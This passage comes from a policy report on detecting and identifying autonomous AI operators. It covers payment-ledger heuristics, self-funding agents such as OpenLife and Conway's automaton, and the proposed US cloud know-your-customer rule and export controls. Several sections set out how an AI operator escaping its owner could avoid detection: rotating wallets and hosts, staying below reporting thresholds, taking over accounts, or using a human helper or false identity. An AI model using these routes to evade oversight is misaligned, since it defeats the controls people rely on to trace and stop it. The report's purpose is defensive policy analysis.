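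- A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the wallet either to appear in a public register of agents or to have paid more than one seller. That left 0.6 percent, or about $154,000.

Both tests assume that an agent shops around while a script keeps paying the same price. Hodge accepts that they may miss single-purpose agents. They would also miss an AI operator that rents the same server at the same price every day, which is the kind of purchase that matters here.

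Varied prices are weak evidence of an agent. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet that made 13.2 million payments in 52 days, or nearly three a second, at 183,820 different prices. It never paused for more than a few minutes, and every payment went to the same address. The payments could come from an agent or from a simple script whose supplier charges by usage. Bitquery calls such wallets agents because of their small, automatic payments, but accepts that the ledger can't show whether an AI is involved.

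Daily rhythm gave the best result. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each wallet's payment rate rose and fell over 24 hours. If the rate follows a smooth daily curve, it is

rate = average × (1 + A cos θ)

where θ goes through one full turn a day and A is the strength of the rhythm. Wallets that paid advertised services had a median A of 0.79, so their busiest moment would be about 8.5 times as busy as their quietest (1.79 / 0.21). The wallets behind the fictitious payments had a median of 0.08, which gives a ratio of only 1.2. Given one wallet of each kind, the measure would tell them apart correctly 85 percent of the time.

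But this separates apparent customers from fake ones, not agents from scripts. The customers' rhythm probably comes from people who start their agents during the day. An AI operator that kept buying all night would have a weak rhythm and be grouped with the fake customers.

Ling and colleagues also trained three models to recognise manufactured activity from features such as the number of payments and active days. The best had an F1 score of 0.864 on 438 wallets. Nobody knew for certain which wallets had manufactured activity, so the score measures agreement with seven human judges, who had seen much the same information as the models. If the judges mistook genuine agents for fakes, the models would have learned to do the same.

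A category called "AI agent" can be misleading too. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) audited one such category in its own classifier of blockchain addresses and found that the largest groups included exchange routers and trading bots. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) separated people, bots and agents by their behaviour on websites, not their payments. One of its classifiers made no mistakes in 600 cases, but only 24 of those cases were human.

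### Schemes that name the owner

Card networks start with a customer a bank has already identified. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents before they can pay and gives them tokens to use in place of the owner's card number. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, approved agents sign their requests so that merchants can recognise them. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase, according to Hodge. Visa has also released a tool that lets agents make card payments from a command line, and Dune, a blockchain data company, reports that more than 20 European banks were piloting it.

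The link to an owner mainly helps with the third test, tying activity to one actor. If fifty registered agents spend one company's money, its bank can add up their payments without inferring a connection from timing or shared funds. On x402, an investigator starts with fifty addresses and has to infer that connection. Registration also identifies the buyer as an agent, and the bank can contact the owner or stop the payments.

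However, the owner's name doesn't show whether the owner or the agent chose a purchase. The name may also be wrong, as when resellers of Claude used stolen cards. An operator can avoid registering by typing a card number into an ordinary checkout page or paying in stablecoins. *The missing infrastructure for AI agents*, by a16z crypto, which invests in such systems, says that agents still have no widely adopted way to prove whom they represent. Where registration is voluntary, few wallets can be matched to an agent. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known live counter, could name the agent behind only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses. There seem to be no published figures on how reliably the card schemes identify agents.

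### What banks get from their own baselines

For decades, banks have compared customers' payments with their normal behaviour, mainly to find money laundering. Software flags transactions that are unusual in size, frequency or destination, and an investigator decides whether to report them to the authorities.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to further questions from law enforcement. At that rate, roughly one alert in 600 would have led to such questions.

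These figures don't give an exact false-alarm rate, because several alerts may lead to one report, and the police may use a report without contacting the bank. The trade group also wanted lighter regulation, so it had a reason to publicise wasted effort. Still, the great majority of these banks' alerts came to nothing, even though the banks had verified customers and often years of payment history. A company watching anonymous wallets that are a few days old would probably do worse.

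The usual limits also work poorly for agents' payments, which Hodge notes are too small to reach nearly any limit on value but frequent enough to exceed nearly any limit on number. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. An agent that spent $30 a day would take 11 months to spend that much in total, while Bitquery's wallet would pass a limit of 1,000 payments in under six minutes. Lowering the value limit or applying the payment limit would flag many ordinary programs.

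### Agents that pay for their own hosting

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can keep itself running by earning and spending resources, without a fixed human sponsor. Several projects are trying to build one, but there is little evidence that any agent has covered its own costs for long.

The most detailed accounts come from *OpenLife* (2026), a project that runs agents on limited budgets. A blog in the name of one of them, samiopenlife, reports spending $2,370 on inference in 79 days, or about $30 a day. The agent had earned $50 in that time, so somebody else must have supplied nearly all the money. Its attempts to earn more kept failing because platforms suspended its accounts, limited its posts or rejected its bids for work. On day 85 a stranger bought its book of essays for $5, which the researchers count as the first income any of their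 agents earned outside an assigned task.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets and issue tokens to pay for their upkeep. Some agents have survived and others have died out. Their wallet keys can be stored in protected hardware that even the person who deployed the agent cannot open, so seizing that person's computer would not give an investigator control of the wallet.

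Conway Research has gone furthest towards removing the human customer. Its software, *automaton*, is meant to run without a human operator for as long as it can pay. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the program checks its wallet balance, cuts back when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. The company's Conway Cloud rents out servers and model access for stablecoins, with no account or identity check, so it doesn't collect the customer details that a proposed American rule would require cloud providers to collect. Neither source reports how many of these agents have covered their own costs.

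The activity of an agent of this kind should slow as its balance falls and recover after a deposit, which might make it recognisable. The public ledger shows both the balance and the payments, so anyone could look for this pattern, but nobody seems to have tried. The pattern may not distinguish agents from people, many of whom also spend less when they run short of money.

Having a wallet doesn't make a program an AI operator. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets a program pay without human approval but doesn't enable it to make its own decisions.

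### Rent as a signal

This kind of operator has to pay rent for computing power. A customer who pays on the first of every month has intervals of 28 to 31 days between payments, which give a coefficient of variation of about 0.03. That is nearly as regular as a timer, but the regularity comes from the provider's billing system. Every other customer on the same terms has the same coefficient, so it is almost no help in identifying who is paying.

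Regular rent payments may not appear on x402. Coinbase explains that the protocol has no recurring bills, only payments for individual requests, though a customer can use it to top up prepaid credit. An operator's rent might therefore appear as thousands of tiny payments or an occasional large one, depending on the seller. The operator could also change wallets or providers between payments. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects such systems to treat each host as disposable, so the recipient of the rent would keep changing.

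The source of the money is a better lead than the date of the bill. Chainalysis found that about 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, so someone has to keep funding them. Ling and colleagues traced the first deposits of the three self-paying wallets to two exchanges, Binance and Gate. Exchanges usually have to identify their customers, so an investigator with legal authority could ask them for the account holder's name. Like the shared cards in the distillation campaigns, a shared source of funds can link wallets that otherwise seem unrelated.

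Even this link can mislead, because some companies manage wallets for many customers' agents and fund them all from one account. An operator that lived entirely on its own earnings would have customers to trace but no sponsor. The $50 that samiopenlife earned suggests that such an operator would still struggle to cover its costs.

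## The proposed United States know-your-customer rule for cloud providers

Conway Cloud rents servers to any wallet that holds enough stablecoins, so an investigator who traces a payment there finds a blockchain address but no name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Almost three years later it is still a proposal, and export controls that officials designed for a different purpose now serve part of the rule's purpose.

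### Two executive orders

In January 2021, President Trump's Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, added that cloud companies would have to report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models, and would have to make sure that foreign resellers checked identities too.

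Both rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) tied Biden's order to an emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. This legal basis largely explains why the proposed rule covers only foreign customers.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted the rule. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign attackers rent American servers, use them and quickly move to new ones. Some go through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so American investigators may not get a name even with a legal order. When BIS asked in 2021 what data cloud companies already collected, it heard that companies collected no standard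 set, though most wanted an email address and a means of payment.

### What the provider would collect

The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), covers "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition also covers free trials and the rental of whole machines.

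Before opening an account, the provider would have to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If everyone was American, the rule would not apply to the account. Otherwise the provider would collect, for each foreign customer or owner:

- the name, including any other names a business uses
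- the address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, where it is registered and who its beneficial owners are
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses that the customer uses to access or manage the account, with the date and time of each access

The last item is itself a pattern-of-life record. It contains much of what MITRE's example system learns from, and the provider would have to keep it for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. But the provider would collect it to confirm that the account still belongs to the same customer, and the identity requirements don't oblige the provider to build a baseline from it.

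The provider would then check these details using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would also need a written policy on when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account whose owner it couldn't verify.

Foreign resellers would have to do the same, and their American supplier would be responsible for making sure they did. A supplier that knew a reseller had not fixed a problem with its checks would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The supplier would also report to the department each year how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified.

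### Training reports, exemptions and penalties

A provider would have to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days of learning about it. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. Providers would also have to tell the department what tools they used to detect large training runs. The GPU classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari tested would be obvious candidates.

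The rule left the technical definition of a reportable model to later notices. One of the dangerous abilities it mentions is evading human control through deception. However, it covers AI systems that escape oversight only as something a foreigner might train on a rented server, not as possible users of the server.

A provider could avoid the identity checks, but not the training reports, by running an approved programme to deter abuse. It would have to identify "red flags", such as suspicious documents, unusual activity or a complaint from a victim, then watch for them and respond. The department would look favourably on providers that helped the police or joined a consortium to share data in ways that protect privacy.

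This exemption would let a provider rely on knowing how its customers behave instead of knowing their names. That is reasonable for stopping attacks but less suitable for tracing an AI operator. In the distillation campaigns, Anthropic could tell from behaviour which accounts belonged together, but it needed other evidence to discover who was behind them.

The department could also ban or restrict customers from a particular country, or particular foreign customers, if it found they were using American cloud services for attacks. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face finished in four and a half days.

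Breaking the rule could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For deliberate violations, the maximum was a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

### A proposal in limbo

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to require training reports and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers check identities. Trump's 2021 order remained in force. It covers customers who sub-lease a service as well as those who rent it directly, so the department could still finish the identity checks and perhaps some of the rules for resellers. Read strictly, though, the 2021 order may not require the department to finish them, because it only told the department to propose regulations, which it has done.

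The proposed rule has shown little sign of going further. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three important rules that BIS planned to issue, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones, but not the cloud rule. Important rules normally go to the White House for review before publication. On 4 December 2026, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the official list of rules awaiting that review, did not show the cloud rule among those submitted since the end of July.

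Two summaries of the department's wider plans also omit the know-your-customer rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists a proposed rule on cloud computing products, but that rule is part of a programme about risky suppliers, not customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's selection from the 2026 agenda, doesn't include the know-your-customer rule even among those the department has withdrawn. The rule therefore seems to be dormant, and no cloud company has to follow it.

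### Controls that follow the chip

Export controls now impose some customer checks, but these concern who benefits from American chips. BIS issued a policy statement on the subject in May 2025. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) traces it to "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter may need a licence because of what it knows about how its goods will be used. According to Kharon, BIS warned that a licence might be needed for American chips or cloud services used to train or run models for companies headquartered in China, if the exporter knows from public information or from the customer that the work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

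Unlike the proposed cloud rule, the statement covers running a model as well as training one. BIS also published a list of warning signs that chips might be diverted, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling to run them. That sign could expose a front company, but it would not flag an AI operator that rents a few processors from a genuine data centre.

National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded at the time that no American export control would restrict renting out cloud computing once BIS had formally withdrawn the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. That was fair for ordinary customers, because the catch-all controls depend on what the provider knows.

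BIS has since moved closer to requiring checks on cloud users. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. BIS (2026) requires, among other conditions, that recipients have adequate security procedures and that the chips be independently tested in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* adds that recipients need know-your-customer procedures and that their licences restrict whom they may serve remotely. A data centre that buys these chips therefore has to check its own cloud customers, but the rule covers only a narrow range of older chips.

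Chip factories have similar duties under a January 2025 rule, which requires them to vet the companies whose designs they manufacture. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) confirms that the rule was still in effect in mid-2026. Similarly, under guidance that BIS (2026) issued on 31 May, the need for a licence can depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so buying through a subsidiary in another country doesn't avoid the control.

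### The remote access rule of November 2026

The biggest change came on 19 November, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips from renting them in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

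Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across a data centre and any others linked to it. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so the threshold corresponds to

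12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

That is enough for a serious AI company and far more than an AI operator would need to run a few copies of itself. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

The new November rule and the proposed cloud rule cover quite different customers. The November rule concerns large users from a few countries, mostly China, in data centres abroad, and appears not to cover a server already in Virginia. The proposed rule would have covered a Portuguese student using a free trial on that server, but not an American company renting 10,000 chips in the same data centre.

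In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly. The November rule does not depend on that bill, because it attaches the duty to the export of the chips.

### Checks at the model provider

Buying access to a model through an API doesn't count as renting infrastructure under the proposed rule, because the provider chooses the software. The rule therefore probably would not have covered most of the traffic in the distillation campaigns. Model providers have introduced their own checks.

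In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so one person would take about 12 years to verify 50. This limit makes it much harder for one actor to hold many accounts in a real name, unless the actor has many other people's documents.

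Anthropic asks some customers to prove their identity. Since September 2025, it has also refused service to companies more than half owned by companies in regions it doesn't serve, including China. This restriction resembles the ownership test in the export controls, though Anthropic adopted it voluntarily.

These checks cover both American and foreign customers and apply to inference, so they are more relevant to AI operators than the proposed rule. But each provider sets its own policy and keeps its own records. A customer who fails a check at one company can try another, or run an openly available model on a rented server.

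### The argument for record keepers

The best-known case for identity checks on cloud customers is Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for a know-your-customer scheme, an idea borrowed from banking. They argued that governments can control rented computing more precisely than chips, because a provider can limit how much a customer rents and cut off access at any time, while a government can't easily recall a chip once it has left the country. A government could also use records of large customers to spot sudden advances in AI that it might otherwise miss.

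Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to apply only above a threshold of computing power, which governments would adjust as AI developed, so that it would not affect ordinary developers working below it. A year later, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues extended the argument, proposing four jobs for compute providers: keeping AI systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. They argued that providers could do much of this with information they already had, because it shows whether a large job is training or inference and how much computing it uses.

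The proposed rule would have required providers to keep records but to verify much less. They would have had to check a customer's name carefully, but the customer's activity would have mattered mainly if it involved training a large model. This is a weakness because *Governing Through the Cloud* found that names and addresses are among the easiest details to fake.

The threshold is the bigger problem for finding AI operators, because an operator could work for months without coming near it. It spares small customers paperwork and keeps the focus on frontier training, which was the purpose of the 2023 scheme. The identity checks in the proposed rule had no minimum size, so they would have been more useful for finding operators, although they were harder to justify as AI policy.

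### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Some respondents to BIS in 2021 thought identity checks would fail because skilled attackers would get round them. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed with the aim of the policy in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but also expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. The distillation campaigns give this objection some support, since resellers opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards.

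An identity check can be useful even if some customers get past it. Each new account would need another set of convincing documents, which makes it more expensive to split work among many accounts. Reusing a document would link the accounts that shared it. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting split training runs relies on checks of this kind.

Most commenters who addressed the cost expected it to be substantial. BIS accepted that some companies would face new costs, and it offered the exemption and allowed each provider to adapt its checks to its size and risks. The rule would also burden honest customers. If a provider had 400,000 honest foreign customers and wrongly rejected 1 percent of them, it would turn away 4,000 people, probably far more than the number of AI operators it stopped. Having a person review the rejections could correct many of these errors, but it would add to the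 provider's costs.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. The rule would create a store of addresses, card numbers and logon times for millions of people, nearly all of them innocent. BIS maintained that the rule was consistent with privacy law, and the text would require providers to prevent unauthorised access to the records, for example by encrypting them. These safeguards would reduce the risk of theft, but providers would still hold a record of when and where each foreign customer worked. For a customer who manages a server by hand, that record would describe a person's pattern of life, which is what the term originally meant. One stated purpose of the rule is to make it easier for the police to request such records.

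Other commenters warned that foreign customers might move to foreign cloud companies if the government could ban them from American ones. To address this, Egan and Heim proposed international agreement on similar checks. The November export rule takes another approach. It covers American chips in data centres owned by foreign companies, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it simply by leaving an American cloud. But this works only while foreign data centre operators want American chips, and it doesn't stop a small customer from switching to a provider that asks fewer questions.

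### An AI operator opens an account

An identity record would add the owner's name to the baseline of an account's activity. If that activity suddenly changed, the provider could contact the owner, and if several accounts had the same owner, it could examine them together. Shared timing or a shared wallet alone shows only that accounts probably have the same owner.

Whether the name leads to the AI operator depends on how it gets its computing power.

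| Source of computing power | What the proposed rule's records would show |
|---|---|
| A foreign owner rents a server for it | The owner |
| An American owner rents a server for it | Nothing, because the rule exempts American customers |
| A foreigner agrees to open an account for it | The helper, but not who makes the decisions |
| A company with foreign owners rents a server | The company and its human owners |
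| A foreign reseller supplies the server | Whatever the reseller collected and checked |
| It takes over someone else's account | The victim, if foreign |
| It uses processors that its developer assigned to it | Nothing, because there is no customer |
| It calls a commercial model through an API | Probably nothing, because this isn't infrastructure |

The first two rows show that the rule would be an odd way to find AI operators. The same agent could do the same work on the same server, and whether there was a record would depend on its owner's nationality.

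The rule would work best against a service like Conway Cloud, if the service was American or operated in the United States. Only an individual or an organisation can be a customer under the rule, so a program that signed up by itself with a wallet and no human name would not qualify. The provider would have to establish whether a person or company was behind the account, and would need a policy for refusing or restricting the account if it couldn't. An AI operator that had escaped its owner would then need a person's help or a false identity.

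The rule is weaker when the customer is a company, because a beneficial owner must also be an individual. If an AI system made every decision at a small company, it would have what most people would call substantial control, but the form would have no place to list it. The company could truthfully list two shareholders who hadn't looked at its accounts in months, though an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

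The form also has no question about the account's purpose. American banks must understand the purpose of a customer's account to judge what activity to expect. A cloud provider that knew only a customer's name and address would still have to guess whether heavy use at 3 a.m. was normal. Kimpson's GPU monitor did so well partly because the operator had declared the work in advance.

The proposed rule would probably have changed nothing in the Hugging Face intrusion, which combined two rows of the table, the developer's own processors and other people's accounts. At best, if a foreign customer had lost control of an account, the infrastructure provider would have had a log of the unfamiliar addresses from which the agents managed it. The log could have helped investigators afterwards, but the provider would have noticed the activity during the attack only if it was already comparing new logons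 with old ones.

### What a redraft could change

The easiest improvements would be to the form. A provider could ask what the customer expects to use the account for, whether software will manage it without a person approving each step, and, if so, which person is responsible. The second answer would not identify AI operators, because many honest customers would say yes and some dishonest ones would say no. But the provider could compare the answers with the account's activity, and would have reason to contact a customer who had declared a small website but was running a dozen agents day and night. The definition of control could also cover companies that an AI system runs, by requiring them to name a person who can stop it.

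A redraft could also cover model providers and the resellers of their services, so that buying tokens would require identity checks as renting a server would. It would also set a common minimum standard for OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks, so that a customer turned away by one company could not simply switch to a laxer competitor. Compliance would be most expensive for the smallest model providers.

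The rule could easily be amended to require reports of large inference jobs as well as training, but this would probably not be very useful. The threshold would have to be high to spare ordinary companies, whose agents now produce enormous amounts of traffic, and an AI operator could stay far below it. Requiring providers to report accounts of any size that appeared to have no responsible person would address AI operators more directly. However, providers could rarely be sure, and the experience of banks suggests that they would file a great many reports to be safe.

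Extending the checks to American customers would close the largest gap, but BIS probably can't do that under emergency powers over foreign transactions, so Congress would have to pass a law. Every American student who wanted a server would then have to show identification. Exempting small customers would make this more acceptable, but it would also exempt most AI operators. The only way to avoid this tradeoff seems to be for providers to check small customers only after something else has raised suspicion.

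The records would also be more useful if companies could compare them. The proposed rule allows cloud providers to share information about threats, and a new version could extend this to model providers and payment companies. The companies could match coded versions of card numbers or identity documents without revealing the originals to each other, and look at the underlying records only when several accounts matched. This would help most against an actor with many accounts at different companies, because no single provider can see them all.

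Identity checks at sign-up can't catch stolen accounts, so a redraft could also require providers to compare each new logon with the account's history and warn the owner of anything unusual. Providers could use the access records that the rule would already make them keep. An AI system running on its developer's own processors doesn't sign up for a cloud account, so a duty to know who is using those processors would have to fall on the developer.
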